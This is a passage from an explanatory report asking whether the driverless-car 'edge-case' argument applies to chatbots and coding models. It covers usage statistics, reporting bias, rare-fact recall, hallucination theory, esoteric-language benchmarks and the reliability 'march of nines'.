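A few broad topics account for most ChatGPT messages. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up 77% of messages in June 2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Programming accounted for 4.2%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found a mix close to the global one, with somewhat less technical help. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three categories still led in August 2026. But use for images and other media had grown a lot since a new image model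 came out in April, reaching 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that its figures leave out business accounts and the coding product Codex, so they probably understate technical work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a finer classification that matches conversations to a list of tasks people perform in American occupations. In its report on "economic primitives" (2026), a sample from November 2025 contained more than 3,000 different work tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations on Claude's website and app, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up 6%. By February 2026 the top ten's share had fallen to 19%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the top ten's share was 33%.

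The less common tasks form a long tail. In Anthropic's data for August 2025, the least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 12.7% of conversations, and the company compared the distribution to Zipf's law. With 3,000 categories, each of those in the bottom 80% would come up in about one conversation in 19,000 on average. As with driving, rare events are still frequent in absolute terms. At 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would get a request that occurs once in 100 million messages about 25 times a day.

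Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had appeared in earlier samples. This is weak evidence that Claude's users rarely ask for new things, because the list of tasks is fixed and a new kind of request is counted under the closest existing task. Anthropic also leaves out small groups to protect privacy. In its August sample of a million conversations, a group had to include at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, which excludes anything rarer than about one conversation in 67,000. These statistics are good evidence about common requests but provide little evidence about the rarest ones.

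A common task can also have its own long tail. Requests for a chatbot to fix a bug all fall into one category, although the bugs may have nothing in common except that a program doesn't work.

The mix of requests changes over time too. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). The surge is predictable and the questions resemble last year's, but new tax rules may have changed some of the answers.

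### What people write down

A car's camera records rare events about as often as they happen, but people who write web pages choose their subjects and tend to choose unusual ones.

A software bug that affects one computer in ten million would affect 100 computers out of a billion. If one of the 100 owners posts the error message and a fix, the other 99 can find the post, and so can a company that collects web pages to train a language model. Drivers don't normally publish accounts of steering around a mattress in the road, and such accounts wouldn't include the steering angles that a car's software needs.

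Researchers call this selectiveness reporting bias, after work by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people try to communicate efficiently and tell each other something useful, so they leave out what everyone knows. Text therefore over-represents unlikely events and under-represents likely ones.

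Extra writing about rare events can greatly improve how well text covers them. Suppose software faults follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2, while posts about them follow one with an exponent of 1.25, because each occurrence of an odd fault prompts more writing than an occurrence of a common one. A log of n faults, recorded as they happen, covers the kinds down to a rank proportional to n^0.5, while n posts reach a rank proportional to n^0.8. The faults beyond rank r have a combined probability proportional to 1/r, so cutting the share of uncovered faults by a factor of ten would take 100 times as many log entries but only about 18 times as many posts. The posts' heavier tail is an advantage here because more of them deal with rare faults.

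These exponents are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The contrast with driving is also only partial. Companies search their logs for unusual scenes, and drivers upload dashcam clips of strange events for the same reasons that people write about them. But a company's logs contain only scenes that its own cars encountered, whereas a single witness anywhere in the world can write about an event, and people can also write about events that have never happened.

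A single post may still not be enough for a model to learn from, if Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are right that noisy training makes rare examples harder to learn. Copying helps because other sites quote and repost popular answers, but people copy the most obscure posts least.

Reporting bias also creates gaps, because few people write down obvious facts, such as that grass is usually green. Some of the edge cases in text, in Koopman's sense, are therefore facts too ordinary to mention. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier research had found that smaller models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the bias, but the results for GPT-3 and Google's PaLM suggested that very large models can overcome some forms of it from text alone.

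Other things are missing because nobody published them. The counts of source code above cover only public code, but many companies keep theirs in private repositories, with internal libraries and conventions that no outsider has seen. Some knowledge isn't written down at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices among the things that are only sparsely documented in text. It also lists languages with little presence online and the history of places whose records went online late.

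Users can supply some of what a model's training data lacks. A programmer who wants Claude to reorganise part of a private program can give it the whole codebase. Anthropic contrasts this with a request for a sales strategy for an important customer, where much of the relevant knowledge may be in the heads of the people who deal with that customer. Private code is therefore a smaller obstacle than unwritten knowledge.

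### What counts as one kind

The exponents for roads, text and code can't simply be compared to see which has the heaviest tail, because the exponent, like the unseen share, depends on what counts as one kind. Gabel and Su repeated their comparison with looser rules for what counts as a match, and their results show how much the answer can change. The figures below give the share of the median project that a programmer could assemble from 20-token pieces of other projects.

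| What may differ between two matching pieces | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| The names of variables and functions | 59.5% | 48.1% | 72.2% |
| Those names, plus up to four of the 20 tokens | 98.5% | 96.9% | 99.2% |

In the median C project, 92%, 40% or less than 2% of the code is new, depending on how closely code must match existing code to count as a repeat. The strictest rule overstates the novelty, because renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. The loosest rule ignores differences that matter, since one wrong token, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", can be a bug.

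Whether requests to chatbots look repetitive or varied also depends on how they are categorized. When Anthropic sorted Claude conversations by what they produced, such as an explanation or a report, it needed 30-odd categories, and the top three covered 43% of conversations. When it sorted them by work task, it needed more than 3,000 categories, and the top ten covered about a fifth.

The exponent varies between programs even under a consistent rule. Pierret and Poshyvanyk (2009), in *An Empirical Exploration of Regularities in Open-Source Software Lexicons*, studied the words in 142 open-source systems. A results table from their university, William & Mary, lists exponents of 1.23, 1.20 and 0.94 for three Haskell programs. By the formula for the unseen share, cutting that share tenfold takes about 220,000 times as much data at 1.23 and a million times as much at 1.20. The formula doesn't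 apply at 0.94, which is below 1.

Changing the level of detail can shift the exponent further than that. Suppose an engineer sorts road hazards into broad kinds and finds they follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 2. A colleague then splits the kinds into varieties. The most common kind, a car stopped in the lane, has only one variety. The second most common has two equally common varieties, and so on down to the hundredth, objects fallen off lorries, which has a hundred.

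The i-th kind has a probability proportional to 1/i^2, so each of its i varieties has a probability proportional to 1/i^3. The first i kinds contain about i^2/2 varieties. A variety at rank r therefore belongs to a kind whose rank is about √(2r), and its probability is proportional to 1/r^1.5. The exponent has dropped from 2 to 1.5, although nothing on the road has changed. To cut the unseen share to a tenth, the fleet needs 100 times as much driving by the engineer's count and 1,000 times as much by the colleague's.

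The engineer's count is more useful if the car should respond the same way to everything that falls off a lorry. But if the car should drive over a flattened cardboard box and brake for a ladder, the colleague's count is closer to what the software has to learn.

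## How language models perform on rare facts, unfamiliar code and new problems

Almost every long passage of text or code that people write is new, and people routinely use language models on such passages. Nobody would use the models if they failed on everything missing from their training data, so the second premise of the edge-case argument can't hold for all text and code. It may still hold for some kinds of case, depending mainly on whether a model can work out the answer from other things it has learned. Similarly, a person who knows how to add can find the sum of two numbers that no one has added before, but can't work out a stranger's birthday.

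### Facts that few documents mention

A language model picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, so one would expect it to learn common facts best. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how strongly a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant training documents. To find these documents, they used software that recognises the people, places and things in a text and links each to a database entry. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

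BLOOM-176B is an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It correctly answered 25% of trivia questions when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

The count is only a rough guide, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. Rare questions might also be harder, so the researchers looked at how well people answered a second set of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the rarest facts, so the rare questions were probably not harder to understand, though the facts could still be harder to remember.

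A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again from scratch after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, but hardly changed on questions for which few had been, because the first model already did badly on those.

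Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data or larger models would fix poor performance on rare facts. Five text collections, built separately by different groups, largely overlapped in which facts they covered well or badly. Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was so slow that, by a calculation in the body of the paper, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15 parameters.

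Adding relevant text to the prompt worked much better. With the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, models did best on the rarest facts, just as people had. Even a simple keyword search that added three paragraphs to the prompt improved accuracy on all the questions, most of all on those about rare facts.

### Obscure facts in newer models

The extrapolation from BLOOM now looks too pessimistic, at least for facts in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, checking separately whether a model had stored each fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the fact and asked it to complete the passage. To test recall, they left out the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. One might ask where Oasis played their first gig,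 and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed the recall test only if it usually got all four right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. With written reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

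These models therefore cover rare facts better than their plain answers suggest. But companies probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models cover facts that appear only in obscure sources, such as parish council minutes.

Models still make many errors on harder tests. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions, such as how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in the 2017–18 season. Without search, the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions it attempted. With search tools, models score almost perfectly.

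The score without search exaggerates how often models get ordinary questions wrong, because the researchers had discarded questions that all the leading models they tried could answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also picked questions that were difficult for a group of open models. The near-perfect score with search may make the models look better than they are, since every question in *SimpleQA Verified* has an answer on a known web page.

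In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, rather than answer a chosen set of questions. They checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and other selected web sources. In a random sample, these sources supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and were not enough to settle 30.5%. The unsettled claims could be true but obscure, or they could be plausible inventions. Search can extend a model's coverage only to facts that somebody has written down where the model can find them.

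### Why base models get birthdays wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts with the base model, which has been through only the first stage of training and has learned only to predict text.

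"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls a fact arbitrary if its answer is random and independent of every other fact. Birthdays come close, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict another. The singleton rate is the number of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. It is the Good-Turing estimate of how often a new example would involve a fact that is missing from the training data.

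Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. This share, 20%, is the singleton rate, and about the same share of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the data. A base model imitates its sources, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be for such people. It has to guess these dates, and a guess is right about once in 365 times, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be wrong.

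The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate - 2/W - (35 + 6 ln N)/√N - miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Here W is 364, so the second term takes off about 0.5 percentage points. With N at 100 million, the third takes off about 1.5. The error rate is then at least 18%, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this example, so the bound is not far from the best possible.

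The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements were all about one million celebrities, 95% of the people in the data would appear only once, but the rate would still be 20%. The theorem assumes that questions come in the same proportions as the training data, and a model would do much worse on questions about people picked at random. It also assumes that everything in the training data is true. False statements would probably add more errors.

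The remaining condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires a weaker form of calibration, in which answers that the model gives more than a certain probability make up the same share of its output as of real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it toward meeting this condition, because a model that violated it could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

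A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", though this makes it less well calibrated. Later training can teach it to give that answer, but most popular tests give no points for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, and subtracting nine points for each wrong answer, so that an answer with exactly a 90% chance of being right gains nothing on average.

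The bound does not predict how often a given model will err. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the size of the effects varied a lot with the model and the data.

It also applies only to arbitrary facts. In an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because it can learn the rules behind them. They also found no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times in the training data, but the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured show that models can get these wrong for other reasons.

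Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem about rare driving scenes also treats the right answers as arbitrary, meaning that knowing one doesn't help to predict another. This fits birthdays much better than objects in the road, because a system that has learned to avoid a sofa can often apply the same response to a mattress.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

Early chatbots did not always apply the same rule as well to rare cases as to common ones. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, it recovered the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in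 internet text as a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes.

Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was as text. GPT-4 decoded one cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% of the time when it was improbable. It counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and the number 30 is much more common in text.

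GPT-4 had partly learned the rule, since memorised answers could not explain how it got half the improbable word lists right. But its training to predict text also made it favour likely wording, which helps with most writing but causes errors when the correct answer is an unlikely string of words.

Models that reason in writing before they answer have reduced the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early example, OpenAI's o1, in the same way. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better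 at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, decoded a cipher but kept questioning its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". The model then failed to encode a text with a shift of three. In everyday use, its doubts would often be justified, because nonsense is usually a sign of a mistake. A model that can run code can decode the message more easily by writing a few lines of Python, which will work equally well whether or not the text makes sense.

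Unfamiliar wording can also matter outside laboratory tasks such as ciphers. Badhe and colleagues describe a benchmark on which models often failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standardised English. Millions of people speak this dialect every day, but it can still be an edge case for a model in Koopman's sense.

### Programming languages that few people use

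Rare programming languages allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the problem the same and change only the language. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five leading models 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. All five models also had to solve the problems in five languages that programmers invented largely for amusement. Brainfuck has eight commands, four of which move along a row of memory cells or change a cell's value by one. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play.

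The models failed almost completely, even though they received each language's documentation and, in some versions of the test, could revise a program up to five times after seeing what went wrong. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested models on four of the same languages, this time as agents that could save files, run their code any number of times, and submit up to three solutions to each problem. The table gives the best score of any model in the first test and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the second.

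| Language | Public repositories with that tag on GitHub | Best score in March 2026, with at most five revisions | GPT-5.4 as an agent, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 such repositories, so Sharma and Chopra took the low scores in March as evidence that models struggle outside their training distribution. But these languages are also designed to be awkward, and people find them difficult too. Rarity alone can't explain the scores, since models scored lower on Whitespace than on Befunge-98, even though Whitespace has more repositories.

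GPT-5.4 was one of the models that failed in March, so its success in June did not come from a newer model. The logs show that the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, instead of writing Brainfuck by hand. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-byte program, which passed every test. In Python it could name each memory cell and reuse pieces that worked, instead of keeping track of every position as it had to in Brainfuck.

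When the researchers prohibited generators, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. The agents generalised by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and they used the interpreter, the program that runs the code, to find errors in the translation.

Being able to run code was not enough on its own, as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and solved only 11.3% of the problems across the four languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%. Yet all six agents in the study scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test that uses real bugs from popular Python projects. Agents with similar scores on familiar code can therefore differ greatly in how well they generalise. Written advice to use generators did little to help the weaker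 agents. With a small library of working helper code that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, but Haiku stayed at 7.

Models also get more from examples when a new language resembles one they know. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports that models given documentation and a few examples wrote some correct code in four other obscure languages, though much less than in common ones. According to Sharma and Chopra, the four languages derive from Python, so the examples could build on what the models already knew. In Sharma and Chopra's own test, three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

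Unfamiliar code can also be ordinary Python arranged in an unusual way. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led the AI team at Tesla, encountered this in October 2025 while writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that coding agents were good at routine code but "not very good at code that has never been written before". As with the ciphers, the models produced likely text instead of what the task required. Karpathy had written his own method of synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

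The June 2026 tests show that strong agents can now write correct programs in languages they have hardly seen. This weakens Karpathy's remark as a general rule but doesn't directly address his complaint. Each test problem was short and standard, and its output could be checked automatically. It is harder to check automatically whether new code suits the unusual design of a large project, because a program can pass every test and still be in the wrong style.

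### A conjecture that nobody had settled

The answer to an open problem can't have leaked into a model's training data, as a test question may have. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts describes the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in her field.

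The conjecture is about walking along the edges of a shape with flat faces. On a cube, which has six faces, the walk between opposite corners takes three edges. Shapes in higher dimensions can have many more faces, and the longest necessary walk gets longer. The conjecture held that the length of this walk never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces, such as its square or cube. The simplex method, a standard way to plan things like deliveries and factory schedules, searches for the best plan by moving from corner to corner along such edges. If even the shortest route is very long, the method will be slow however it chooses its turns.

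The disproof shows that no fixed power is enough. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

Coverage in the training data can't explain this result, because there was no existing disproof to copy. The model had presumably been trained on decades of work on related shapes, including Francisco Santos's 2010 counterexample to an older and stricter version of the conjecture. In Koopman's terms, the disproof is more like a new combination of known parts than an outlier. But people who prove theorems also start from published work, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right combination.

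One solved problem that was missing from the training data refutes the claim that learned systems always fail on such problems. It doesn't show how often they succeed, since a company will announce the problems its model solves and may not report its failures.

### Whole freelance projects

Most paid work can't be checked by a program the way a formal proof can, so the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) relies on human evaluators. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and the evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

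The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% took just over a year and is equivalent to going from six of the 240 projects to about 99.

Each project is new in that the training data is unlikely to contain the finished work for that client. But the kinds of work are mostly familiar, and an agent may fail because a project is long, involves software it uses clumsily, or depends on taste. Claude Fable 5.2's 59% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often it fails on edge cases. The rise does count against the prediction that progress on varied, realistic work would stall at a low level.

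### Where a model can check its answer

A language model can't work out an arbitrary fact from other facts, so the fact must appear in its training data or in a source it can look up. Models can generalise when problems have structure, and their strongest results on new problems come from tasks where they can check their answers.

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a program has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, and a test shows which ones work. With 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. If a model made 300 different guesses at a person's birthday, there would be an 82% chance that one was right, but identifying it would require a source.

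Checks also help during training. Karpathy told Patel that a model makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem, and the training program then reinforces everything the model did in the attempts that reached the right answer. He thinks the method is crude because it also reinforces the wrong turns in those attempts. Still, it can make up for a lack of examples in the training text by teaching a model to solve problems for which nobody has written out a solution, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer.

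Many practical tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease, require both factual knowledge and reasoning about the particular case. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt described the patients' signs and symptoms. Looking up the disease might help, but the model first has to identify it as a possibility. A doctor may also need weeks to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

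Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones, although they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. It fits their view that AI has disproved a famous conjecture while an agent still falls short on most freelance projects. But the *Remote Labor Index* tests open-ended work, and the best score on it has risen about sixteenfold. Performance on open-ended tasks can improve fast while still lagging behind performance on verifiable ones, and there is no common scale for measuring whether the gap is growing.

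## Whether the argument was valid for chatbots and coding models

Critics of driverless cars began applying the edge-case argument to AI in general in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT came out. Some expected learned systems to keep making mistakes on rare cases. Others thought these mistakes would keep AI products small or dependent on people, and a few expected progress to stall. A system can keep making mistakes while becoming more useful every year, so continued mistakes don't show that products will stay limited or that progress will stop.

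### How the argument spread beyond cars

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks used driverless cars to question forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He called a self-driving car "a lower bound on human level intelligence" because an AGI would be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least as long.

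The logic is sound if AGI has to include driving, but it doesn't apply to an AI that writes software and can't drive. It also depends on Urmson's estimate being fixed. If work on language models led to AGI sooner, the AGI could drive, so driverless cars would arrive at the same time.

A year later, Casado and Bornstein (2020) applied the argument to the business of AI. In *Taming the Tail*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in start-ups, they argued that companies that depend on machine learning often have worse finances than ordinary software companies because of the long tail. Models did well on common inputs and badly on rare ones, so developers kept collecting data and retraining. At some point, they wrote, developers may need ten times as much data for a twofold improvement. If each customer's users asked a chatbot different questions, the company selling it would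 have to do a lot of work for every customer.

If a twofold improvement means half as many errors, this rule of thumb is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30. DeepMind later found a similar exponent, 0.28, for how the reducible part of a language model's loss falls with more data. So Casado and Bornstein may have been about right on how slowly more data improves a model. But a company that trains one general model can collect the data once and sell the model to everybody. Casado and Bornstein saw this possibility, and wrote that models like GPT-3 might greatly reduce the work for each customer, though few companies were relying on them yet.

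After ChatGPT appeared, critics compared chatbots to driverless cars. Marcus predicted in 2023 that the failures of driverless cars would recur in automated doctors, automated psychiatrists, home robots and all-purpose virtual assistants, probably for years. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised NHTSA on safety, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driverless cars and chatbots both guess what should come next from patterns in earlier data, and that both struggle when the world doesn't match that data.

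In one of Cummings's examples, a car from Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The car's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected correct lidar readings. Cummings expected language models to have similar trouble with anything too new to appear often in their training data. Search tools have since reduced this problem for chatbots, because a model can look up a new event before it answers.

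The prediction of a stall was vaguer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), Brooks warned in January 2024 that there might soon be "yet another AI winter", a period in which funding and interest dry up.

### Average performance and the cost of failure

In 2022 language models were improving quickly while driverless cars seemed stuck. Vance (2022) argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* that this was because benchmarks score a model's average performance, while a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. A very good text model of the time made about three errors in 100,000.

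This comparison exaggerates the gap. Readers replied under the post that few driving decisions are life-or-death, and that a driver can correct most bad ones a moment later. Engineers have also spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving of mistakes. But the distinction between average and worst-case performance still holds. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is too small to distinguish a system that fails once in a million cases from one that fails once in a billion.

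Vance thought some uses of language needed the same reliability as driving. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and Vance guessed from news stories that its staff shout racial slurs at customers about ten times a year. To do as well, a chatbot taking orders could offend no more than one customer in 2.5 billion. Vance had worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs, and people had to approve in advance everything it could say.

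For most chat, though, failures do much less harm. A user who gets nonsense from a chatbot can run it again, but a crash can't be undone. Cummings conceded this, writing that a language model may give you nonsense but "a self-driving car can kill you". A car must also react in a fraction of a second using a small onboard computer, while a chatbot runs in a data centre and can take longer to respond.

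Casado eventually came to a similar view. In *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, Casado and Wang (2023) still used driverless cars as an extreme example of a business that has to handle the tail correctly, but they called correctness "overrated" for the new models. Two of the most popular uses, creative content and companionship, often have no right answer. In coding, the user corrects the model along the way, so the vendor doesn't have to pay people to do it. Casado and Wang's firm invests in AI and had an interest in this conclusion. Even so, they dropped only the premise that errors are intolerable, and did not argue that models had learned to handle the tail.

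In 2023, an AI researcher who had lost about a dozen bets on driverless cars thought it would be a mistake to conclude from this one case that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. He had bet in 2016, at even odds, that people in ten American cities would be able to hail a driverless car by July 2023, but Waymo did not reach ten cities until 2026. He thought other fields might differ because driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance and snap judgements, whereas software engineers can test their code and think it over. But he had also learned that the gap between fairly good performance and good enough performance is much larger than benchmark scores suggest, and he expected to find it throughout machine learning.

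### The march of nines

Karpathy thinks the comparison with driving holds for serious software. He had a flawless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 and thought the product was nearly ready. He told Patel that a "march of nines" followed, in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. In about five years at Tesla, he saw two or three nines of progress, and more were needed.

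He thinks production software has the same problem, because a single mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He makes an exception for vibe coding, in which someone describes a program to a model and uses the result without checking it closely. Patel raised the common objection that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. But Patel also pointed out that an agent writes code constantly, so it would do seven years' worth of work in much less time.

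The march of nines explains why products arrive late, but it doesn't imply that progress stops. If each nine takes the same amount of work, each round of work cuts the failure rate tenfold. But with a Zipf exponent of 2, a learner that only memorises needs 100 times as much data for each additional nine. So if Karpathy remembers correctly, Tesla's progress can't have come from data alone.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, compared the speed of progress in several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. METR reports that time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's driving software, it used the distance between failures, which was doubling about every 20 months. At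 that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years. METR found no field in which progress had clearly fallen below an exponential trend, though it warns that benchmark tasks are probably easier than real ones.

A model that succeeds half the time still needs a lot of supervision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons are roughly five times shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. METR's usual formula, in which the odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task gets half as long, gives the same result. The table extends this formula to stricter standards for a model with an eight-hour horizon.

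| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 1.6 hours |
| 99% | about 2.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 10 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the true figures could be quite different. But they show how a model can complete a day's work half the time and still be far too unreliable to do it unsupervised. By the same formula, each further nine of reliability takes about 3.8 doublings of the horizon, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Karpathy's march of nines therefore seems to apply to software too, at roughly four times Tesla's pace.

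Some people go further and treat robotaxis as evidence that AGI is a long way off. They argue that driving looks like a narrow skill and that companies have had years of data and billions of dollars to master it, so AI that still can't drive everywhere is unlikely to match people at everything soon.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that driving is easy. Casado and Wang note that the brain has had hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to evolve language. Tasks that people find easy may therefore be harder to automate. The limits of a car's computer also make driving harder to automate. Slow progress in driving is some evidence that robots will take a long time, but weak evidence about software.

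### The three premises in chat and software

The first premise, that rare cases never run out, holds for chat and code because almost every long text and every new program differs from earlier ones in some way.

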